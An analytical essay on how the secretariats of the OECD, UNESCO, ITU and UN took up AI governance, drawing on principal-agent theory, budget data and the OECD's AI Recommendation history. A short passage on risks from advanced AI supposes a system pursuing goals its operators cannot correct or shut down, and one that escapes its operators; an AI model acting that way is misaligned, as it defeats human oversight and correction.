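# How international secretariats expanded their mandates into AI

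## What are international secretariats, and which ones work on AI?

An international secretariat is the permanent staff of an international organization, as distinct from its member governments. The best-known example is the staff of the United Nations in New York. Secretariats write background papers, run meetings, collect statistics and draft much of what governments later sign. Formally they act on members' instructions, but they often take up subjects that their organization's founding treaty never mentions. Artificial intelligence has been one of these subjects since about 2016. Four secretariats have been especially active on it: those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the United Nations itself.

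Many other international organizations also moved quickly into AI. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) draws on an inventory by the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states. The inventory lists 166 AI governance initiatives by international organizations from 2015 to 2021, and 154 by national authorities. I would not rely on that comparison, because the ratio clearly depends on what the compiler counts. The OECD's own database held more than 700 national AI policy initiatives in 2021.

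It is harder to say how much of the expansion into AI was caused by secretariat staff, and whether it has left the world better prepared for dangerous AI. Any answer depends on what a secretariat can do without its members' permission.

### How an international organization works

Governments create an international organization by treaty and keep the final say over it. UNESCO is a fairly typical case. Its General Conference of all members sets the direction, approves the programme and budget, and adopts common norms. An Executive Board of 58 elected states meets twice a year to oversee the work. The Secretariat, under a Director-General, prepares proposals and carries out what the two bodies decide. The ITU has the same structure, but its bodies have different names. All its members meet in a plenipotentiary conference every four years, and a Council of 48 states governs between conferences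 (ITU, 2025).

The head of a secretariat serves the organization and also speaks for it in public. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General and the staff may not take instructions from any government, and the Secretary-General may bring any threat to peace before the Security Council without being asked.

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, examined how several AI agreements came about. Experts, companies and civil society groups typically took part while the text was still a rough draft, and governments then negotiated the final wording among themselves. In the Council of Europe's talks on an AI treaty, states shut observers out of the key stage because the United States did not want its positions made public. Natorski concludes that states remain the decisive actors, but also credits UN bureaucracies with "a very active role" in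 putting AI on the UN's agenda. Both can be true, because someone who picks the topic or writes the first draft may shape a decision without voting on it.

Secretariats also have some leeway after governments vote. Goitsemang's *Review of management and administration* (2026), written for the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN system's external oversight body, found that UNESCO had no central digital system for tracking what became of its governing bodies' decisions. Follow-up was scattered across five programme sectors, so a government that wants to know what the staff did with a resolution three years ago may have to ask.

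### Mandates and money

A mandate is the set of tasks that member states have formally given an organization, by treaty, resolution or decision. The organization's operational scope, the work its staff actually do, can be wider. Mandate expansion means growth in either one, and staff sometimes take on new work before member states formally authorize it. Some mandates are very broad. UNESCO's is to contribute to peace and security by promoting cooperation through education, science and culture, which could cover almost any question about AI.

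Critics who think expansion has gone too far call it mission creep. The complaint comes from members as well as outsiders: when Goitsemang surveyed the states on UNESCO's Executive Board, several delegations wanted to cap it. (Only 32 of the 58 answered, six of them in part, so this is a sign of unease and no more.)

Assessed contributions, which are membership dues set by formula, are one of the two main sources of money for new tasks. At the OECD, every member pays for a common core of work, which made up 53% of the 2019 budget, according to the OECD's *Secretary-General's Report to Ministers 2019* (2019). Each member pays an equal share plus an amount that rises with national income. Another 27% of the budget went to programmes of interest to a smaller group of members or to special policy fields, which have separate scales of payment.

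The ITU's dues work differently, because each state chooses how many "contributory units" to pay. The ITU's *Biennial budget of the Union for 2026-2027* (2025) sets the unit at 318,000 Swiss francs a year, and member states have signed up for just under 356 units. Companies and other non-state members also pay, at a lower rate. The ITU expects another 29 million francs or so over the two years from processing satellite filings, a source of income that most secretariats don't have.

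Earmarked contributions are voluntary payments tied to a purpose that the donor chooses. At UNESCO they have grown larger than members' dues, known as assessed contributions. Goitsemang's figures show voluntary contributions rising from $392 million in 2016–2017 to $1.09 billion in 2024–2025. In the latter period, assessed contributions came to $685 million, and about 85% of the voluntary money was tightly earmarked. The review warns that UNESCO could turn into a "project factory" in which donors' preferences crowd out the goals that members agreed on. UNESCO's management replies that donors impose the restrictions, which is presumably right but doesn't reduce the problem. A government that cares about AI can therefore pay for work on it without first persuading every other member to raise the dues. The OECD's programme on AI and work, begun in 2020, has German leadership and support.

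Dues are steadier, but a large member can still stop paying them. UNESCO lost about 22% of its regular budget after the United States and Israel stopped paying in 2011. The United States rejoined in 2023 but announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). UNESCO's regular budget ceiling for 2026–2027 is $610 million, but it has a fallback spending plan of $534.6 million in case the departing states do not pay their 2026 dues, according to a document from its oceanographic commission, IOC-UNESCO.

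### Recommendations, standards and treaties

The texts that come out of these organizations differ a good deal in force.

A recommendation is guidance that governments adopt together. It creates no legal duty to comply, though it can carry procedural duties. UNESCO's members, for example, must submit a recommendation to their own national authorities within a year, and must report on what they did with it. Non-members can also adhere to a recommendation. By Natorski's count, the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI had 47 adherents in 2024, including non-members such as Brazil and Argentina.

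A technical standard is a detailed specification, for example of how two networks exchange data. Companies follow standards so that their products work together, or because customers insist. A standard becomes compulsory when a national law or a contract refers to it. World Trade Organization rules make this more likely, because they generally require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. The ITU calls its technical standards "Recommendations", but they are different from the recommendations of UNESCO or the OECD.

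The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in 2024, is a treaty, so it binds the states that ratify it. Lawyers call binding texts like this "hard law" and the rest "soft law", and Tallberg and colleagues treat the two as ends of a scale. Soft law is quicker to agree, and governments will accept language in it that they would never ratify, but a government that ignores it faces few consequences. The AI texts that governments have negotiated at the OECD and UNESCO are at the soft end of the scale.

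Sometimes states can govern AI without a new treaty. They can interpret an old rule as covering AI, as they might with the laws of war and autonomous weapons, or they can amend an existing treaty. Tallberg and colleagues give the example of the 1968 Vienna convention on road traffic, which gained provisions relevant to self-driving cars through a 2015 amendment. An organization that already oversees a treaty, and therefore its secretariat, starts with an advantage when members want to extend that treaty to AI.

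### The four organizations compared

The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Personnel Statistics* (2025) is the only source that counts staff at UNESCO, the ITU and the UN by the same method. The Board, on which the heads of the UN system's organizations sit, counts only people with appointments of a year or more. Its figures here are for the end of 2024, though a newer set exists for the end of 2025. The Board does not count OECD staff because the OECD is outside the UN system. The OECD budget figure below comes from an encyclopedia article, *OECD*, and is only a rough guide. The UN budget figure is from Scoop's *General Assembly Approves $3.45 Billion UN Regular Budget For 2026* (2025).

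| Organization | Founding purpose | Member states | Staff, end of 2024 | Budget per year | Part that handles AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Economic growth, employment and trade (1961) | 38 | Not in the UN count | About €903 million (2023, unofficial) | AI Policy Observatory (staff); Working Party on AI Governance (government delegates) |
| UNESCO | Peace through education, science and culture (1945) | 194 (March 2025) | 2,384 | $305 million regular budget (half the 2026–2027 ceiling), plus voluntary money | Mainly the Social and Human Sciences Sector |
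| ITU | Connecting national telegraph networks (1865) | 194 | 765 | CHF 160 million (2026) | Mainly the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau |
| UN Secretariat | Serving the UN, whose first purpose is peace and security (1945) | 193 | 33,262 | $3.45 billion regular budget (2026) | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |

The Board labels its largest row "UN" rather than "UN Secretariat", so it may include some neighbouring offices. The total has probably fallen since, because the 2026 budget largely follows a proposal to cut staffing by nearly 19%. The UN's regular budget also excludes peacekeeping. For UNESCO, Goitsemang gives a higher figure of 2,535 staff in 2024, plus 2,525 "affiliate personnel", such as consultants and people on service contracts. A count of staff alone therefore leaves out about half the people who do UNESCO's work.

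The Board sorts staff by grade, duty station, nationality and source of funds but not by subject, so its figures don't show how many work on AI, though the fraction is surely small. The figures do show that the organizations differ. More than nine in ten ITU staff work at its Geneva headquarters, while about half of UNESCO's staff work outside its Paris headquarters. ITU's members also include over 1,000 companies and academic bodies as well as states.

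UNESCO and the ITU belong to the UN system, but each has its own treaty, governing bodies, budget and elected head. The UN Secretary-General can chair a meeting with their leaders but cannot give them orders. UN ODET, the Secretariat's digital office, describes itself as the "system-wide focal point" for digital and emerging technologies, a role that falls well short of authority over the agencies.

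### Why advanced AI may need coordination between states

"Advanced AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The gravest worries about them include loss of human control, severe misuse, and large accidents. Humans would lose control if a system pursued something its operators did not intend and they could not correct it or shut it down. Severe misuse includes using a system to help make a biological weapon or to attack a power grid. A large accident could happen without bad intent if, for example, many hospitals or banks came to depend on the same model and it failed in all of them at once.

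At a summit in Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in a declaration on the safety of the most capable AI models. As Natorski recounts, they singled out risks in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and accepted that the harm from these models could be "serious, even catastrophic".

Tallberg and colleagues give two main reasons for governing AI internationally. Its effects cross borders, and the companies that develop it can operate under several jurisdictions at once. They also describe a race in which a state that regulates lightly may gain an edge, the others feel pressure to match it, and all end up with less safety than they would have chosen together. An agreed minimum would leave all of them better off, provided that each could trust the rest to keep to it.

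I find the case for international coordination convincing for some AI harms but not for others. Tallberg and colleagues describe failures including an Australian scheme that wrongly issued 400,000 welfare debts and a Dutch algorithm that pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty. Both were dreadful, but neither needed an international organization to fix it. The case is much stronger for an engineered pathogen or an AI system that has escaped its operators, because neither would stay in one country.

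It is less clear that the coordination has to be universal. The same paper notes that a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe do most AI development, so a deal among a few governments might achieve more than an agreement signed by 193 countries. But countries that host no leading developer would also suffer from a catastrophe, and they would have no say in the smaller deal.

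### Ten dates, 2016 to 2026

- **2016:** The OECD holds its AI Foresight Forum.
- **June 2017:** The ITU hosts the first AI for Good summit in Geneva.
- **May 2019:** OECD governments adopt the Recommendation on AI, which contains the OECD AI Principles.
- **November 2021:** UNESCO's members adopt the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.
- **November 2023:** Governments at the first AI Safety Summit issue the Bletchley Declaration.
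- **September 2024:** UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact, which covers AI governance.
- **January 2025:** The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies comes into being.
- **July 2025:** The United States announces that it will leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.
- **August 2025:** The UN General Assembly creates a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
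- **November 2026:** The month set for the ITU's four-yearly plenipotentiary conference.

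## Why do secretariats expand their mandates, and what limits them?

Political scientists who study mandate expansion disagree about what secretariat staff want, where staff get their influence and how closely governments can watch them. Most of the evidence comes from policy areas older than AI, such as refugees, development, energy and the environment.

### Delegation and control

Explanations usually start with principal-agent theory, which began as a way to study delegation inside firms. Member states are the principals, who delegate tasks, and the secretariat is the agent that carries them out. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal can take back.

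Governments delegate to secretariats because staff have time and knowledge that ministries lack. The same knowledge makes staff hard to supervise, since an outsider often can't tell how much work a task needed or which options a report left out. Hawkins and colleagues use "slack" to mean an agent acting independently in ways its principal does not want. Slack can be shirking, where staff put in too little effort, or slippage, where they move policy toward their own preferences. Mandate expansion counts as slippage only when member governments don't want it, even if the idea came entirely from staff.

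Governments can screen candidates before appointing them, monitor staff, and punish them, for instance by cutting the budget. Doing this takes time and money, so governments do not control staff completely. Autonomy is the freedom to act independently that staff still have under these controls. It differs from discretion, which is leeway that governments grant on purpose. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit but little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for particular results.

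Governments find it harder to supervise a secretariat as its membership grows. *Staff Growth in International Organizations* (Vaubel, Dreher and Soylu, 2003) explains that each government pays a smaller share of the costs, so it gains less from catching waste, and it must persuade more of the others before anyone can act. Governments that want very different things may delegate fewer tasks in the first place, but staff who control the agenda can exploit these disagreements, and members will struggle to agree on reforms.

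Governments exert their firmest control over secretariats in budget talks. Wagner and Chasek's *Follow the Money* describes the secretariat of the UN Convention to Combat Desertification, a treaty on land degradation. In 2007, an objection from Japan alone left it without a budget until governments held an emergency session in New York. In 2009, just after the financial crash, its executive secretary asked for a 16 percent increase. Governments approved 4.29 percent and ordered the secretariat to include versions with no growth in its next proposal. The parties to the biodiversity convention eventually told their secretariat not to propose an increase of more than 5 percent. These governments limited what staff could request as well as what they received, presumably because an opening proposal shapes the talks.

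States can also limit a secretariat through their control over who leads it. Hall recounts in *Moving beyond Mandates* that the United States forced out the head of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, who had insisted on inspecting the United States as thoroughly as other members.

In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, Barnett and Finnemore (1999) identify a gap in principal-agent theory. To predict slack, a researcher has to know what the agent wants. This is easy enough with a lawyer, whose interests predate the client, but a secretariat begins with a mission statement that its principals wrote, so it is not obvious where separate preferences would come from. Hawkins and colleagues answer that their framework deliberately assumes nothing about preferences, and that researchers can add whatever assumptions fit the case. This is a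 fair defence of the framework as a tool, but it implies that principal-agent theory can explain when staff have room to expand their mandate and needs further assumptions to explain why they would.

*More control-less agency slack?*, a comparison of eight major organizations, found that weakly controlled staff don't necessarily pursue their own policies and that tightly controlled staff don't necessarily obey, so something besides control seems to matter in practice.

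### Growth, survival and the choices of leaders

The American economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that officials want bigger budgets, which bring more posts, better chances of promotion and more secure jobs. A new subject gives staff a reason to ask for more money, and the people they hire then have their own interest in keeping the work going. In a milder version of the argument, staff seek survival rather than growth, and look for new work when the old work is losing money or attention.

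Vaubel, Dreher and Soylu tested the growth motive on 27 organizations between 1950 and 2001. They measured the elasticity of staff to membership, which is the percentage growth in staff divided by the percentage growth in member states. An elasticity of 1 means that staff grows in proportion to membership. In the organizations whose membership grew, staff increased by 3.2 percent a year on average and membership by 2.5 percent, which gives an elasticity of 1.28. In a regression that also allowed for differences in tasks, the elasticity was 1.36. The ITU was one of only two organizations whose own long-run elasticity was significantly above 1.

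This evidence is suggestive but far from proof. The regression result holds only if long-run trends in staff size stay in the data. Large organizations also need disproportionately more coordination, so staff could grow faster than membership even if no one acted out of self-interest. The same data also show how strongly governments can resist this growth. Staff numbers grew by 4.6 percent a year before 1985 and by 1.2 percent afterwards, and UNESCO's staff shrank by 2.1 percent a year. Vaubel, Dreher and Soylu attribute most of the slowdown to the United States, which cut its contributions to some organizations and temporarily left others.

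Some officials don't want their organizations to grow. Barnett and Finnemore mention that many staff at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed expansion in the 1990s. The best-documented case is the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which Hall studied using more than fifty interviews and sixteen years of speeches and board decisions.

UNDP began in 1965 with no environmental task. In the early 1990s governments set up the Global Environment Facility, a fund for problems such as climate change and biodiversity loss, and UNDP was one of three agencies with access to its money. UNDP's environment unit could fund itself with this money without much support from the board. Mark Malloch-Brown became head of UNDP in 1999, during a financial crisis, and decided that it was doing too many things. He closed the forestry programme, set out to cut the central policy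 staff by more than half, and let climate work continue only where it paid for itself.

His successor, Kemal Derviş, did take up climate change, though he gave no major speech on it in his first year. In 2007 he made it central to his address to the board, and UNDP published a large report arguing that climate change threatened human development. The published summaries of the board's decisions from 2005 to 2007 don't mention climate change. In 2008 the board approved a strategy that included helping countries adapt to it, and Japan gave $92.1 million for adaptation programmes in twenty African countries.

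Hall concludes that the head of an organization decides whether to expand its mandate. Heads consider the available funding, whether the new subject connects to the organization's existing expertise, and whether they feel a duty to act. Those who decide to expand then lobby member states to endorse the decision. Malloch-Brown may have shrunk UNDP to protect its survival, as a defender of Niskanen could argue, but if growth and cutbacks both count as evidence of self-interest, Niskanen's theory no longer predicts much.

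Hall acknowledges having had no access to records of private meetings between UNDP and governments, which weakens the account because a few donors might have asked for climate work privately. Hall responds that officials on both sides described the heads as leading the change, and that the public record fits what they said. This makes it less likely that governments directed the change but doesn't rule it out, and governments had created the fund that made the work possible.

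Leaders also run different types of organization. In *Money or Mandate?*, Hall (2015) argues that an organization's type explains how it engages with climate change better than state pressure, available money or links between issues do. Organizations that supervise a body of international law, for example, stay close to their core mandate. In *Displacement, Development, and Climate Change*, Hall (2016) compares UNDP with the UN's refugee agency and the International Organization for Migration, and tracks changes in rhetoric, policy, structure, operations and mandate separately. The separation is useful because an organization whose head talks about a subject for years may never hire anyone to work on it.

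### Expertise and the power to define a problem

Barnett and Finnemore trace staff influence to bureaucracy itself. They draw on the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that people obey modern bureaucracies because of their impersonal rules and specialized knowledge. Both make officials look neutral. Officials meet less resistance when they appear to be applying technical knowledge than when they appear to be pursuing a policy, even if they are doing the same thing.

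This authority lets staff classify problems, and the classification suggests who should deal with a problem and what a solution would look like. After the Cold War, for example, UN officials argued that "security" should cover threats to individuals as well as to states, including economic and environmental dangers. Security had been a matter for armies and foreign ministries. The broader definition gave development and human rights staff a reason to work on it, often inside countries that had previously been left to govern themselves.

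Staff can also expand their mandate without wanting a bigger budget, because doing one task well can require taking on others. Barnett and Finnemore give the example of police training that the UN and the European Union provided in non-Western countries in the 1990s. Professional police are of little use without working courts, courts need trained lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law, so a modest training scheme turns into a reform of the whole legal system.

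The political scientist Annabelle Littoz-Monnet argues that secretariat staff use expertise strategically. Officials who want a role in a new field bring in experts early. Before governments have begun to argue about the problem, the experts' reports present it as technical and the organization as a natural place to handle it. She developed the argument from UNESCO's work on bioethics. The World Bank is a broader example. For decades it attracted many of the leading development economists, and its models and reports gave it far more influence over development policy than its share of aid money would suggest.

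Secretariat staff can have influence even when universities, ministries and companies have plenty of expertise, because the knowledge behind that influence doesn't have to be scientific. Barnett and Finnemore accept that rival centres of development expertise have multiplied. The UN refugee agency, however, draws authority from long experience of relief work and from its official role in applying refugee law, neither of which a university can easily copy. Staff who collect information from every member also end up knowing things that no single member knows.

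A realist, who thinks powerful states decide what international organizations do, would say that strong states favour these categories anyway and that staff are just telling their funders what they want to hear. Barnett and Finnemore reply that this hypothesis has to be tested case by case, and the results so far are mixed. *Climate Cascades* (Clark and Zucker 2022) argues that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) turned toward climate change despite opposition from the first Trump administration. Clark and Zucker say that staff who worked in vulnerable countries came to see the problem as urgent, and kept that view as they rotated and rose through the organization. By contrast, Liu's *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, a statistical study of job advertisements, found that US-dominated organizations paid less attention to climate after the 2016 election.

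A secretariat's staff may agree that it should take on a new subject but fail to persuade its largest member. In 2023 Jay Shambaugh, a senior US Treasury official, said that "the IMF should not be experts on climate issues", even though the Biden administration, in which he served, supported international cooperation on climate. So a government can agree with staff that a subject matters but want another organization to handle it. In 2025 the next administration's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that climate, gender and social policy were crowding out the IMF's core work.

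### How bureaucratic expertise goes wrong

Barnett and Finnemore claim that the habits that make a bureaucracy competent can also defeat its purpose. They call such failures pathologies and describe five kinds.

Staff may fit their goals to the procedures they already have. UN officials organized elections in war-torn countries because an election marked the successful end of a mission, even where they had reason to think it premature. Staff may also apply a general formula where it doesn't fit, as critics say the IMF did when it prescribed budget cuts and high interest rates in the Asian financial crisis. Small exceptions to a rule can accumulate until staff forget they were exceptions. The refugee agency once insisted that refugees return home only voluntarily and in safety, but over the years its staff began to weigh that principle against other goals, such as peace-building.

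Isolation from criticism is another danger, especially when most of the staff share one profession. The anthropologist James Ferguson found that the World Bank's description of Lesotho had little in common with the actual country, but included exactly the problems that the Bank knew how to solve. Finally, different parts of an organization may hold incompatible views of its mission. In Bosnia, the UN tried both to remain neutral and to protect civilians from one of the parties, and it failed to protect them adequately.

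Of these, the Lesotho case is the most worrying for mandate expansion, because staff who enter a new field will naturally notice the parts that resemble their old one and may miss what is new.

Barnett and Finnemore give good reasons to look for these failures in an expanding secretariat, but they chose cases that had gone badly, so their argument can't show how common such failures are. They present the link as a tendency that grows stronger when an organization has a vague mission and gets little feedback on its results. They also admit that they knew of no study of how exceptions become normal in international organizations.

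### New organizations and outside partners

Staff can also extend their influence beyond their own organization by helping to design a new one. Tana Johnson makes this argument in the book *Organizational Progeny* (2014). An earlier paper, Johnson and Urpelainen's *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012), explains why governments would let them.

Suppose a new problem comes up and no existing organization suits it. Governments could design a new body alone, but they have never run one and may design it badly. They could instead ask experienced staff from existing organizations to design it, but those staff have little reason to work hard at it because the new body may take away their own money and tasks. So governments offer them leeway over the design to encourage effort. In standard principal-agent theory, governments give less leeway to agents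 who disagree with them. In this model, they may have to give such agents a good deal of leeway if they need the expertise badly enough.

The joint UN programme on AIDS, UNAIDS, fits the model well. By the early 1990s six organizations, including the World Health Organization and the World Bank, were running separate AIDS programmes and competing for donations. Donor governments demanded a single new body. The six secretariats openly opposed it, but the donors then asked them to design it. Their staff gave their own organizations permanent seats on its board and added five seats for civil society, which broke with long UN custom.

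The OECD's staff did something similar on a smaller scale. After the 1973 oil shock, a minority of OECD members used the organization's unanimity rule to block joint action, so the others created the International Energy Agency. OECD staff took part in the design talks and won their Secretary-General the right to nominate the new agency's executive director.

Johnson and Urpelainen found that staff from existing bodies had helped to design 65 percent of the international organizations in a random sample. Some of those staff may have done little more than run the meetings. But Johnson and Urpelainen also report that staff had more leeway where governments needed more expertise, and that the organizations governments designed alone were mostly forums for discussion. This is decent evidence that staff shape new bodies, but weaker evidence that they bring them into existence, since their model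 assumes that the demand comes from governments.

Another route is what Kenneth Abbott and colleagues call orchestration, which means steering others through support and coordination instead of binding orders. A secretariat usually can't compel anyone, but it can offer information, publicity or official recognition to companies, cities and charities, who can then do things that governments have not agreed to do. If the effort goes well, governments may find it easier to adopt it than to stop it.

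The secretariat of the UN climate convention took this route after the Copenhagen summit of 2009 failed. In 2011 its executive secretary launched Momentum for Change, an initiative to publicize climate projects, with money from several foundations. By 2016 it was included in the budget that governments approve. Wagner and Chasek read this as recognition of the project's value, but also as a way for governments to bring it under their control.

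Orchestration depends on the goodwill of partners, who can leave, and of governments, which can object. An independent income helps a secretariat withstand those objections. The climate secretariat, for example, drew revenue from the Clean Development Mechanism, a market in emissions credits that it also regulated. *The Case of the UNFCCC Secretariat's Clean Development Mechanism Regulation* (Michaelowa and Michaelowa, 2024) argues that this income strengthened the secretariat's influence over what governments delegated to it.

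When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and its biodiversity counterpart ran short of money and began looking for it elsewhere, member states increased their own funding. According to Wagner and Chasek, they did so because they saw that outside funders would weaken their control. Still, voluntary money has become a large part of the climate secretariat's finances. Between 1996 and 2019, its core budget grew from $9.2 million to $33.8 million, while its planned fund for supplementary activities grew from $1.3 million to $32.1 million.

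### Five signs of staff initiative

These theories suggest what evidence to look for when it is unclear who started an expansion. The table lists five signs that staff led it, each with the evidence that would point to governments instead.

| Sign of staff initiative | What would point to government direction |
|---|---|
| Staff begin the work before a governing body authorizes it | A resolution or decision comes first and spells out the task |
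| Staff write the first draft of the text that governments later adopt | A government submits the draft, or gives staff detailed instructions for it |
| Staff describe the issue in the organization's existing vocabulary | Governments used the same description earlier, in their own proposals |
| Staff build expertise or data that others come to need | Governments commission the data and choose the experts, or have equivalents at home |
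| Staff look for money after the work has started | A donor offers money for a stated purpose, and the work follows |

Principal-agent theory suggests that staff with a lot of autonomy will start work before it is authorized. UNDP ran climate projects for more than a decade before its board endorsed a role in adaptation. Such work can be a misleading sign of autonomy, though, because a board that knows about a project and says nothing may approve of it.

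Governments know that first drafts matter, which is why the parties to the desertification treaty began to dictate the contents of budget proposals. But staff write drafts they expect members to accept. A secretariat that correctly guesses what its most important member wants will produce a draft that only looks independent. How governments changed a draft, and whether any of them had asked for it, are therefore better evidence of a secretariat's independence than who wrote it.

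The vocabulary sign comes from Barnett and Finnemore's point about classification. UNDP's staff presented climate change as a threat to "human development", a term that UNDP already used for its main subject. This is probably the weakest of the five signs, because a government that wanted UNDP to work on climate would also have had good reason to use the phrase, to show other members that the subject belonged there. Knowing who used the phrase first can help, if the records are good enough.

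Expertise is better evidence that a secretariat acts independently of governments when its staff built that expertise without being asked. In the UNAIDS case, the six secretariats already had the knowledge that donors needed, so the donors could not easily do without secretariat staff who opposed them. If governments had ordered and paid for that knowledge, it would show only that delegation was working as intended.

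Whether the money or the work came first is often the easiest sign to check, because budgets and grants have dates. Momentum for Change ran for years before it entered the governments' budget, which suggests that staff drove it. UNDP's early climate work suggests the opposite, since governments had created the Global Environment Facility and its money drew UNDP in. Judged by authorization, however, the same work looks like staff initiative. Such cases are common enough that no single sign is conclusive, and the best evidence is a dated record of who proposed what, who paid, and who had already said no.

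## How did the OECD secretariat make itself a source of AI policy and data?

The OECD secretariat began its work on AI with a half-day event in 2016. Ten years later, its staff run a policy database, an incident monitor and a reporting scheme for AI companies, and European law uses the OECD's definition of an AI system. These staff work in the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation and answer to the Digital Policy Committee, which is made up of government delegates and was called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy until 2024.

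### From a half-day forum to a Recommendation

Every two years the committee's delegates chose a new technology for a "foresight forum". Earlier forums had covered cloud computing, big data and the internet of things. The delegates chose AI for 2016, and the OECD credited Japan's communications ministry with "strong support" for the choice. That April, Japan had hosted the G7's technology ministers and proposed that they formulate principles for AI development. The OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017) lists eight draft principles from this Japanese work. They were modelled on the OECD's own privacy guidelines and included transparency, safety, privacy and accountability.

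The forum took place in Paris in November. Susumu Hirano, one of the speakers, reported to the Japanese ministry that the OECD event, which usually had plenty of empty seats, was standing room only. At the end, Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's digital economy division, said staff would do analytical work in 2017 and hold a larger discussion that autumn. Then, if the committee's members agreed, the OECD could draft guidance or a Council Recommendation during 2018. A staff member had thus suggested the instrument eighteen months before governments agreed, in May 2018, to start on principles. Her suggestion had support, since speakers at the forum had urged the OECD to write guidelines.

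The conference followed in October 2017. The OECD's *AI* conference summary records broad agreement that the technology needed national and international policy frameworks. Japan stayed involved, and its ministry ran an AI workshop with the OECD at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy. The committee's Korean chair, Wonki Min, moderated the workshop.

In May 2018 the committee agreed to form an expert group to scope principles "to foster trust in and ...". The group had more than 50 members and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. National delegations nominated experts, and the United States sent officials from its State and Commerce departments, among others. OECD staff invited further members. The OECD's *Liste des participants au groupe d'experts de l'OCDE sur l'IA (ONE AI)* lists invited experts from DeepMind, Harvard and the French research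 institute Inria.

The group's final paper became the basis for a draft, which the committee approved at a special meeting in March 2019. Ministers adopted it on 22 May. The background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes the drafting as done "in" the committee and does not distinguish what delegates wrote from what staff wrote for them. All 36 member countries at the time and six others signed up, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's text.

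### Ten principles, and the case for trust

The Recommendation contains ten principles. Five are values for everyone who develops or uses AI:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for law, human rights and democracy, which covers fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Under the other five, governments should invest in AI research, foster an inclusive environment for AI, adopt policies that work across borders, prepare workers for a changing labour market, and cooperate internationally. A revision in 2024 added provisions on misuse, disinformation and the environment. It also added a provision for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways.

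OECD staff presented AI as an economic subject from the beginning. Their announcement of the 2016 forum cited an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that AI could raise labour productivity by 11 to 37 percent by 2035, depending on the country. They treated human-level AI as distant and hypothetical, and limited the forum to "Applied AI", meaning systems for specific tasks. (Several participants replied that policymakers could not ignore the larger possibility.)

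*OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018), a slide presentation for parliamentarians, sorted AI policy issues under seven headings: access, use, innovation, jobs, society, trust and market openness. The headings came from "Going Digital", the OECD's existing framework for digital policy. Safety was listed under trust, alongside privacy and liability.

The OECD gave trust an economic role, because people who distrust AI are slow to adopt it. The preamble to the Recommendation includes the aim of making trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". This framing suited an organization whose purpose is to promote growth, employment and trade. It probably also helped governments that disagreed about regulation to sign the same text.

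### The Observatory and its experts

In a presentation in October 2018, Perset and Nishigata announced that an AI Policy Observatory would open in 2019. They were less sure about the Recommendation, which appeared on their slide with a question mark. The Council adopted the Recommendation seven months later and instructed the committee to provide a forum for exchanging information on AI policy. The Observatory, a website known as OECD.AI, opened in February 2020 as part of the response, but staff had clearly planned it before the Council's instruction.

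A network of unpaid experts started at the same time. By 2024 it had more than 400 members in six groups, on subjects such as AI incidents, computing capacity and the future of AI. Each member government may nominate two experts per group. Under the network's terms of reference (OECD, 2024), OECD staff select the co-chairs after consulting member countries, can invite extra experts, prepare the agendas and draft the reports. The experts may give as little as two and a half hours a month, and those who give so little time will mostly react to text that a full-time official has already written.

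Governments have kept several checks on the secretariat. The committee renews the network's mandate every year, and in 2022 it created a Working Party on AI Governance to direct the work. The OECD describes the working party's members as mainly national officials responsible for AI policy. Staff papers also need the committee's approval. The committee approved *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) before publication, and the paper singles out the US delegation for thanks.

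### Who supplies the data, and who uses it

Governments fill the policy database. Twice a year, the OECD invites a contact point in each participating jurisdiction to report new AI policies through a structured survey, including details such as budgets and target groups. In its report to ministers on the Recommendation, the OECD (2024) counted 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions as of January 2024. In 2026 the OECD still put coverage at almost 70 countries, so the database seems to have stopped adding countries. The Observatory as a whole had more than 50,000 monthly users in mid-2023.

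An entry in the database shows that a policy exists, but not that it works. The report to ministers nevertheless presents the large number of entries as a demonstration of governments' commitment to the principles, even though governments write the entries themselves. Some of its other evidence is even weaker. Its chart of the risks from advanced AI that most worry governments combines answers from only seven respondents, at a time when 46 countries had adhered to the Recommendation.

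The OECD's definition of an AI system has had more legal effect than anything else it has done on AI. It covers any machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit goals, infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, decisions or content, that can influence its surroundings. The word "infers" is presumably there to exclude ordinary programs that only follow fixed instructions. In late 2023, the committee and the Council revised the definition within about a month, partly to make clear that it included systems that generate text or images. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both took up the revised version, so wording from a non-binding Recommendation now helps determine which systems these binding rules cover.

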